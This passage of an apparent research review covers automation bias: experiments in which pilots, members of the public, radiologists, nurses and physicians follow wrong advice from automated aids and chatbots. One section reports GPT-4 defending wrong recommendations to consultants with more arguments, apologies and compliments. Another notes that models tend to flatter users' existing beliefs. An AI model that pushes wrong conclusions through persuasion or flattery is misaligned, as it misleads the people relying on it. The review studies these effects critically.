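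False alarms did more harm than misses in a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. As Schuler describes it, people with a 60% reliable aid that raised only false alarms became less willing to act on its alarms and to trust its silence, and they did worse on a separate tracking task than people with no aid. The aid that only missed events mainly affected how far people trusted its silence. But in experiments Wickens and Colcombe published the same year, student pilots watching for air traffic did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced the two errors equally often.

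In pooled data, Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between how much an aid helped and either the share of real events it caught or the share of its alarms that were genuine. Higher false-alarm rates seemed to go with worse results, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme data points.

Whether people can check an alarm may explain some of the disagreement. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, published in 2014, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false and people couldn't check them, many stopped responding. People ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was genuine, even if checking took some effort. When the experimenters made the other task more demanding, people began to ignore alarms again.

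### Routine work and failures

Engineers can also give an automated system more of the job to do. A basic system might only report a fault, while a more advanced one identifies the cause, recommends a repair or carries it out. As the system takes over more of the work, results generally improve in routine operation but get worse when the system fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to felling trees, since a taller tree falls harder. The loss from a failure is greatest when the system chooses what to do as well as analysing the situation.

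*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots on in-flight icing. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do about it. Pilots made many more correct decisions with the aids than without them when the aids were right, but did worse than unaided when the aids were wrong, especially with the aid that recommended an action. They followed its recommendations even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

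In their own experiment, Manzey and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some worked by hand, while others had an aid that gave a diagnosis, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that carried out those actions once the student approved. All three aids improved results on the main and secondary tasks. When the aid stopped working altogether, only students who had used the most automated version had trouble going back to manual control. But students' tendency to follow a wrong diagnosis without checking it properly did not depend on how much of the work the aid did.

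The two results involve different kinds of failure. A complete breakdown is obvious, and the students coped badly with it because they had lost touch with the manual task. A wrong diagnosis goes unnoticed if nobody checks it. Researchers often call both "automation failure", so a finding that people do worse "when automation fails" doesn't necessarily mean that wrong output misled them.

### What training and a second crew member fixed

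Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Skitka told some students only that they could check the aid's directives, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every directive.

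Only the lesson about the errors clearly reduced how often students followed wrong directives. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary instructions. Those told to check every directive followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be chance, and the "Verify" prompt had no effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The published version of the crew study, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the same split between the two kinds of error.

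Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. The co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, so they may have had little attention to spare, but real co-pilots have other work too. Skitka mentions a companion experiment with trained pilots in which automation bias also persisted in two-person crews. Every crew in the student experiment had the aid, so the results show which remedies reduced errors but not whether any of them improved the aid's net effect.

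People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it can. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, most of them without fully checking it. People who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks. In the team's second experiment of 2012, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

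But some people checked the right information and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of them noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway, while others looked at the reading without taking it in. Requiring people to check would help neither group, because they had already checked.

In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that this kind of overreliance affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's training was a partial exception because it cut commission errors by about a third, but the trained students still followed more than two out of six wrong directives.

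### From alarms to written answers

The 70% crossover is a poor guide to language models. In the studies that Wickens and Dixon pooled, people could see all the raw data the aid used, and they knew from training or instructions that it could be wrong. Skitka's students could catch a wrong directive by glancing at a gauge. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has no comparable way to check the answer, so she may find it harder to reject a wrong one. But she may also know very little about the question, in which case even a mediocre tool could help her do better than she would alone.

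People who used alarms in these experiments also had a better chance than chatbot users to learn how far to trust the help they were given. Schuler's participants found out after each trial whether the alarm had been right, and they adjusted their behaviour in response. Chatbot users often get no such feedback. A chatbot's reliability also varies from one question to the next, so good answers about cooking may give someone too much confidence in its answers about tax.

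Unlike an alarm, a language model usually gives reasons. Reasons can expose a mistake, as when a chatbot justifies its advice with a rule the reader knows has been repealed. They can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest. Experiments with alarms cannot show which effect is stronger.

The results on omission errors probably carry over better to chatbots. A chatbot that leaves a patient's regular medicines off a packing list for a hospital stay fails in the same way as Skitka's aid did when it stayed silent. Students with the aid missed about two in five of those events, while students without it missed almost none, and training did not help. Advice to check what a chatbot writes has a similar limit, because a reader can check every line of the list and still not notice that the medicines are missing.

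## Experiments that give the public wrong answers from chatbots

People seldom say they don't know something when a chatbot can answer for them, even if its answer is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) showed this in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix films. They could decline to answer any question, and some could also get an answer from an AI model.

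The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model trained mostly on text would have to guess. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, guessed wrong nearly every time, but its answers read like statements of fact. One answer was that the pirate ship has a boar's head, "a recurring feature in the series". The right answer is a sea monster or a griffin.

Study 1a had 314 participants. Those without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask it declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment as Study 1b, with 310 new people and saved answers that the model had given in Study 1a. In Study 1b, people declined 44% of the questions without the model and 3% with it.

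The other three experiments added payments and penalties for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 2 (812 people) presented this rule once and included a confidence rating for each answer. Study 3 (843 people) repeated the rule beside every question and left out the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged people to guess. Study 4 (853 people) displayed the model's answer without being asked, much as search engines now put an AI summary above their results.

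| | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid half of Study 2, people without the model rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with the model rated their confidence at 75.9 but answered 10% correctly.

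Marcoccia and colleagues never say directly whether "correct" means a share of all six questions or only of those a person answered, but the percentages must cover all six. The accuracy figures include practically every participant, and anyone who declined all six questions would have had no score if only answered questions counted. Marcoccia and colleagues also write that the AI group answered more questions and still got fewer right. The distinction matters because a score based only on answered questions could fall just because people with the model attempted questions they would otherwise have skipped.

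On that reading, the average unpaid person in Study 2 got 1.7 questions right and 3.3 wrong without the model, and declined to answer one. With the model, the average person got 0.6 right and 5.3 wrong, and declined almost none. Of the two extra wrong answers, about one replaced an "I don't know" and the other replaced a right answer.

### What a better model would have changed

The film experiments measure the harm AI does when it is wrong. They cannot measure its net effect, because the researchers designed the questions to make the model fail. In the sample answers printed with the paper, two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each get five of the six questions right, so anyone who copied either of them would have scored about 83%.

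The participants in Study 4 copied almost everything. One of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, counts as right under the researchers' marking scheme. Another is that the football team wears white with blue trim, and a plain "white" would also count. Someone who copied every answer on the screen would have scored roughly 6% to 11%, and the unpaid participants scored 7%. People scored about 27% alone, so if they copied every model this readily, they would gain from any model that was right more often than that.

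Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who follow advice that is nearly always wrong cannot be sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants didn't know the advice was wrong. Someone who has found chatbots good at trivia and has no idea what is on the bow of the pirate ship has reason to take the answer. Even giving up a half-remembered right answer can make sense to someone who believes the tool is usually right. The experiments do show that people had little ability to spot these errors from the text alone. The paper acknowledges that it is still untested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the tool is usually right.

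Measuring the net effect on the public requires randomised trials, such as those of medical advice from chatbots. But an experiment that mixes right and wrong advice can at least show how large the gains are compared with the losses.

### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three such experiments with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

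In Study 1, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them had a chat window connected to GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. These 238 participants opened the chat for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

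In Study 3, 450 online participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which served as the unaided baseline. Some of them earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All puzzles with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% | about 51% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
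| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 63% |

In Study 1, people with a chatbot scored 14 percentage points lower than the unaided group when the chatbot was wrong and 25 points higher when it was right. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and overall they scored about five points higher than the unaided group. If they had reacted the same way to a worse chatbot, they would have matched the unaided group when it was right on about 36% of the puzzles. These figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chat, so they describe the effect of having a chatbot available, not of reading its answers.

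In Study 3, pay and feedback raised scores whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but the chatbot's overall advantage disappeared. People who were trying harder solved many more puzzles by themselves, so they had less to gain from its right answers and more to lose from its wrong ones. The baseline comes from a single puzzle per person, so the drop from 64% to 63% could easily be chance. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second time limit, which lowered scores by about the same amount with and without the chatbot.

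The paper's term for this is *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong the rest of the time.

The 73% figure probably overstates how many errors the chatbot caused. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones the puzzles already tempt people to give, and people working alone in Study 1 got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who would have written "10 cents" without help still counts as having surrendered if the chatbot gave the same answer. The experiments also recorded only people's answers, not how they reached them, so the data can't distinguish someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing from someone who never read it.

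People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. As with the film questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In Study 1, people with the chatbot were 12 points more confident than people without it, and their confidence did not fall detectably as the number of wrong answers they received went up.

### What makes a wrong answer more convincing

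*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several features of language models that may lead people to rely on them too much. The models write conversationally and reproduce the habits of experts, such as citing sources, organising answers under headings and phrasing them firmly.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of a chatbot's conversational style. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared set and got back false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational, even for absurd claims, such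 as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Because everyone received false information, the experiment does not show whether a conversational style also helps people accept correct advice. It probably does, which would benefit people who distrust sound medical advice.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations and assured wording also raised people's confidence. But the stored answers in the film experiments were only one or two sentences long, so even a short wrong answer can convince people.

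When users ask a chatbot to justify an answer they doubt, the reply may only add to the persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to produce more figures and arguments in its favour. When they pressed further, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. It did this even when the conclusion was wrong.

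Walsh's account gives no figures for how often the consultants changed their minds or how they would have done without GPT-4, so it shows how the model replied but not how much harm the replies did. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the participants were professionals. Language models can also fail in the opposite way. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that they tend to agree with users, which can strengthen beliefs the users already hold. A model may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, so its reply to a challenge is weak evidence of which answer is correct. The GPT-4 study recommends checking facts outside the chat.

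### Paying people to be right

Money made people somewhat more careful with the film questions. Participants who stood to gain or lose $0.10 per question asked the model for help less often than unpaid participants did. In Study 2 they asked 4.9 times out of six, compared with 5.4, and in Study 3 they asked 4.5 times, compared with 5.3. They also got more questions right with the model than unpaid participants did. In Study 4, where they couldn't avoid seeing the model's answers, payment doubled their score from 7% to 14%, which was still only about half of what people scored without the model.

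Paid participants would have done better to decline every question, which cost nothing under the payment rule. Judging by the averages, those without the model lost 3 to 7 cents over the six questions, and those with it lost 36 to 39 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. Payments did increase declining somewhat in Study 3, but the predicted weakening did not appear in any of the three experiments. The stakes were small, and nobody knows whether larger ones would close the gap.

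Shaw and Nave got a bigger improvement by combining payment with feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose from 20% to 42%. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier of all advice. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may matter more in practice, because people asking about their own health or taxes already want the right answer but seldom find out straight away whether they got it.

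### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to add, and most chatbots already carry one. UC Irvine's statement (2025) on the study by Steyvers and colleagues distinguishes two problems that a warning might address. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how reliable people think a model's answers are and how reliable they are. The *discrimination gap* concerns how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a woman is 90% sure of each of ten answers, and six are right. Telling her that the model is right 60% of the time corrects her average confidence but doesn't tell her which four answers to reject.

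Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated diagnostic aid. The aid, which was not a chatbot, labelled each sample "positive" or "negative" without giving reasons. Participants had to decide whether each patient had a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an invented tissue sample. The aid was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on all ten that had one particular mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Anyone who looked carefully could see these mistakes.

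In the first experiment, which involved 175 students, those told that 20% of the aid's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading samples. Those told that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those given no figure misclassified 29%. Emphasising the errors seemed to work better than emphasising the successes, but that difference could be chance. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the misleading samples.

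In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among the 198 participants, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the misleading samples, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. But when the researchers repeated the test with 243 new people, the warning made almost no difference while the aid was on. This third experiment also included a group that classified every sample without help.

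| Average number of errors | Warned, with aid | Not warned, with aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples the aid got wrong | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 50 samples the aid got right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| All 60 samples | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The net effect was negative here too. People with the aid made about twice as many errors overall as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning. These totals are approximate because they come from adding up rounded averages. The aid increased errors because people classified about 97% of the samples correctly by themselves, while the aid was right on only 83%. It prevented about one error on the samples it got right and caused about three on the others. With the film questions, by contrast, people knew so little that even a mediocre tool could have helped them.

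Participants also followed the aid's wrong labels even though they didn't overrate its accuracy. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the aid said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Skitka's students had likewise followed wrong directives from an aid they thought was less reliable than it was. These people would have learned little from a warning about the average error rate.

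The warning did have some effect later, when Vicente and Matute switched the aid off and gave everyone 25 more samples. On the mix of colours that the aid had always mislabelled, people who had used it without a warning made errors 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had never used it. Those who had read the warning made errors 15% of the time, which was not clearly different from the group that never had the aid. Wrong advice can therefore keep causing mistakes after people stop using the tool, and comparisons that end at that point will miss them.

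### Checking tools and hesitant wording

A checking tool, unlike a general warning, can give people information about the particular answer they are reading. Liao and Sundar tested a button for checking whether evidence supported the health assistant's answer. One group had to press it before continuing, and another could choose to. A third saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and a fourth had neither. According to McVerry, trust in the assistant fell only among people who pressed the button. They were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

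Nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the option. Those who did may have been more sceptical from the start, so the button may explain only part of their doubts. The experiment also made checking unusually easy. Most chatbot users have to find a reliable source and compare it with the answer themselves, and those who most need to check often know too little to suspect a mistake.

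Hesitant wording takes less effort from the reader. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kim and colleagues as evidence that signs of a model's certainty or uncertainty change how much people rely on it. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal probabilities, they narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

This works only if the model expresses uncertainty when its answer is likely to be wrong. A chatbot that began every answer with "I'm not certain, but" would be no more useful than a permanent warning at the bottom of the screen, and it could lead people to reject good answers along with bad ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's uncertainty is harder to calculate than that of older systems that only made predictions. A model that gives a high probability to the boar's head on the pirate ship will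 state it confidently, even if its developers have carefully matched its wording to its probabilities.

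## How doctors and nurses respond to wrong advice

Doctors and nurses know more about medicine than the public, so they should be better at rejecting wrong advice, and they do reject much of it. But AI errors have led breast-screening specialists to miss cancers they would probably have found alone, and explanations meant to expose bad advice have mostly failed.

Many of these studies have no group working without advice. They compare clinicians who got wrong advice with clinicians who got right advice, so the difference includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice.

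### Radiologists and a simulated AI system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. They gave each image a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The system was fake, and the researchers chose its suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

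| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes these differences as a fall in accuracy, which could easily mislead readers. The percentages compare ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues report no ratings made without a suggestion, so the percentages don't show that the radiologists did 60 points worse than they would have done alone.

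The missing baseline could reverse the result. If the percentages describe the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of them right overall. If they would have gotten 60% right alone, their accuracy fell by 40 points on mammograms with wrong suggestions and rose by 20 on those with right ones, for an overall gain of about two points. If they would have gotten 75% right alone, the suggestions lowered their overall accuracy by 13 points.

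The effect of experience is also uncertain. To rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, a radiologist has to know the right category and stick to it. A radiologist who knows it 90% of the time and resists the suggestion in 50% of those cases gets 45% right, as does one who knows it 50% of the time and resists in 90% of those cases. The very experienced group's 45.5% could therefore reflect better knowledge, better resistance or both.

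Sánchez adds that an AI system in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these readings. The experiment still shows that even radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average often fail to correct wrong suggestions.

### Prescribing with wrong alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* does include a comparison with unaided prescribing. In the 2017 experiment, 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one medicine clearly dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

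For three of the patients, the software warned only about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew they had no alerts. They could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them to trust the reference if it conflicted with an alert.

| | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
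|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong advice therefore greatly increased both kinds of error. Students missed 29 percentage points more of the dangerous medicines than they did alone, and withheld 57 points more of the safe ones. The paper reports these differences as "28.7% more" and "56.9% more", which a reader could mistake for relative increases. Its figure of 86.6% more prescribing errors with wrong alerts is a relative increase, from 320 to 597, and includes slips such as copying a dose wrongly.

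The net effect depends on how a hospital weighs the two kinds of error. Counting both equally, the students made 0.57 errors per patient alone and an average of 0.78 with the software, because it was wrong for half the patients it was used for. It would have had to be right for about two-thirds of them for the students to do as well with it as without it. If only missed dangerous medicines count, the students did slightly better with the software, missing 43% instead of 49%, because they missed so many alone that even software this bad could help.

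Interruptions and longer patient histories made no clear difference to how often students followed the software's wrong advice or missed things because of it. Students had trouble recognising good advice as well as bad. They overrode some correct warnings, often because the patient already took the medicine or needed it for a particular condition.

### Missed cancers and misleading predictions

An aid can also do harm by failing to flag a problem, as Skitka's did in the cockpit. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of breast images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so it provides little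 evidence about the net effect in a screening clinic.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested ordinary and deliberately biased AI predictions on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to the medical news sites MDedge and Physician's Weekly (2023), each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two of the nine descriptions came without AI predictions and served as the baseline.

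Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and 11.3 points below it when they saw the biased predictions. The 4.4-point gain is closer to a net effect of right and wrong advice, since the standard model presumably made its usual mistakes. On these figures, the losses would exceed the gains if clinicians got biased predictions for more than about 28% of their patients. A hospital might not notice it had reached that point, because a biased model can be wrong mainly about one group of patients, such as the very old, and reliable for everyone else.

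Nurses also did much worse with misleading predictions than alone. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past intensive care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

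In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did alone when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages measure how far the AI moved participants' concern, not how many mistakes they made. Each is a share of the gap between concern for emergency patients and concern for other patients when participants had no AI help. Suppose unaided participants rated their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of four points. If a misleading prediction makes them 100% worse, their concern for an emergency patient falls by four points to 3, the rating they would normally give someone in no immediate danger. At 120% worse, it falls to 2.2. At 60% better, it moves 2.4 points in the right direction.

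The worst predictions therefore did nearly twice as much harm as the best ones did good. But these figures cover only the two extremes, and the net effect on a nurse would depend on how often she saw predictions of each quality, including those in between.

The algorithm tended to fail on cases that participants found easy alone, which is a promising combination in the simple model. Even so, AI Frontiers reports that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that the researchers do not blame a lack of effort or a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey argues that people and AI together must be able to cope with a poor algorithm because no algorithm will be perfect, which is why the team tests them jointly.

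### Whether experience helps

A study of brain scans gives better evidence about experience than the mammogram experiment, because it includes unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery), once with AI findings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm.

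The figures below are the share of readings of those scans in which the reader saw nothing suspicious.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

All three groups did about equally well without AI, so better knowledge of these scans does not explain why they responded to it differently. The inexperienced readers cleared 19 of 30 scans without AI and seven with it. Their resistance rate was at most 37%, which is the rate if all seven were among the original 19. The very experienced readers cleared 19 scans both times, though not necessarily the same 19. With only 30 readings in each group, one or two unusual readers could have caused much of the difference between groups.

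Less experienced radiologists were also more swayed when the suggested mammogram rating was too high, an error that could lead to unnecessary tests. Dratsch and colleagues scored how far radiologists leaned towards such suggestions, and the average was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication.

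Experience probably makes clinicians more likely to resist wrong advice, but it does not protect all of them. The readers who missed cancers in the eye-tracking study worked in breast screening. When nothing has drawn their attention to part of an image and they expect the AI to have checked it already, experts are no more likely than beginners to check it themselves.

Clinicians can follow bad advice without having special faith in machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A junior doctor who adopts an AI's mistaken diagnosis might also have accepted it from a consultant, so comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work can make AI look worse than the help it replaces.

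### Explanations

In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy caused by biased AI models. About half of the clinicians saw explanations, and those for the biased models openly showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant information. This should have helped clinicians spot the bad reasoning and reject the advice. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which does not help a doctor work out why a patient is struggling to breathe.

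The clinicians may not have understood what the explanations meant. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image a model's prediction was based on, but not why that part led to the prediction, so a doctor has to work out the fault herself. Jabbour said that researchers need better ways to convey the reasons for a model's predictions to clinicians. Sánchez points to a deeper problem: many explanations are approximations made after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same one. If an explanation doesn't describe the model's actual reasoning, a doctor can't use it to find the fault in that reasoning.

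In the study by Morey and colleagues, the notes on patients' vital signs did not make misleading predictions less harmful. Notes shown without a prediction helped and hurt in much the same way as predictions, but to a lesser degree.

Explanations also add little when the AI is generally useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when the researchers added images highlighting what had influenced the AI. The gain from the highlighted images was small enough to be chance. The neurosurgeons worked through the three stages in order, so part of the gain from the predictions may have come from looking at the scans again.

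AI explanations may do beginners more harm than good. *Study*, a news report (Solan, 2026), describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of junior medical students. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. A student who knows little about a disease has few ways to find the flaw in a plausible explanation.

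One study suggests that explanations may help people tell good advice from bad. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw which parts of the face it had used. When the AI was wrong, confidence fell by an average of 0.154 among those who saw the explanation and 0.056 among those who did not. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 and 0.296, respectively. The uncertainty in both differences is large, and a drop in confidence does not always lead someone to change their answer.

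### Physicians trained to question ChatGPT

Clinicians could also learn in advance how language models go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual medical references. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

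Physicians who received error-free recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. On a broader score, which covered their reasoning and proposed next steps, the averages were 84.9% and 73.3%.

The difference on the flawed cases was probably larger. If the first-choice figures cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, physicians got about 62% of the flawed cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so some of the physicians never saw the errors.

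Like the mammogram experiment, the trial compares right advice with wrong advice. If these physicians would have solved 62% of the cases alone, the wrong advice did them no harm and the right advice helped them greatly. If they would have solved 85% alone, harm from the wrong advice accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The trial also cannot show whether the course worked, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have followed many more of the errors, or just as many. Skitka's experiment did have an untrained comparison group, and the lesson about automation errors helped, but only partly. The Pakistani physicians' results show that doctors can still make serious mistakes after 20 hours of training, but not that hospitals would be better off without the training.

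Telling people to check the advice seems to be a weak safeguard. The students in the prescribing experiment knew the alerts were occasionally wrong, and the researchers had told them always to check the drug reference. They still withheld the safe medicine from almost two-thirds of the patients with a false warning.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations should make a model's answers easier to check, because a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. They built a system called CORA, which searches medical texts before a language model answers and then shows the passages the model used. In the experiment with physicians, CORA searched clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and Llama-4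 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers, generated the answers.

The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and decided whether to change their own. This gave 736 decisions in total.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
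|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The gain comes from the 110 answers that physicians corrected, minus the 23 that they spoiled:

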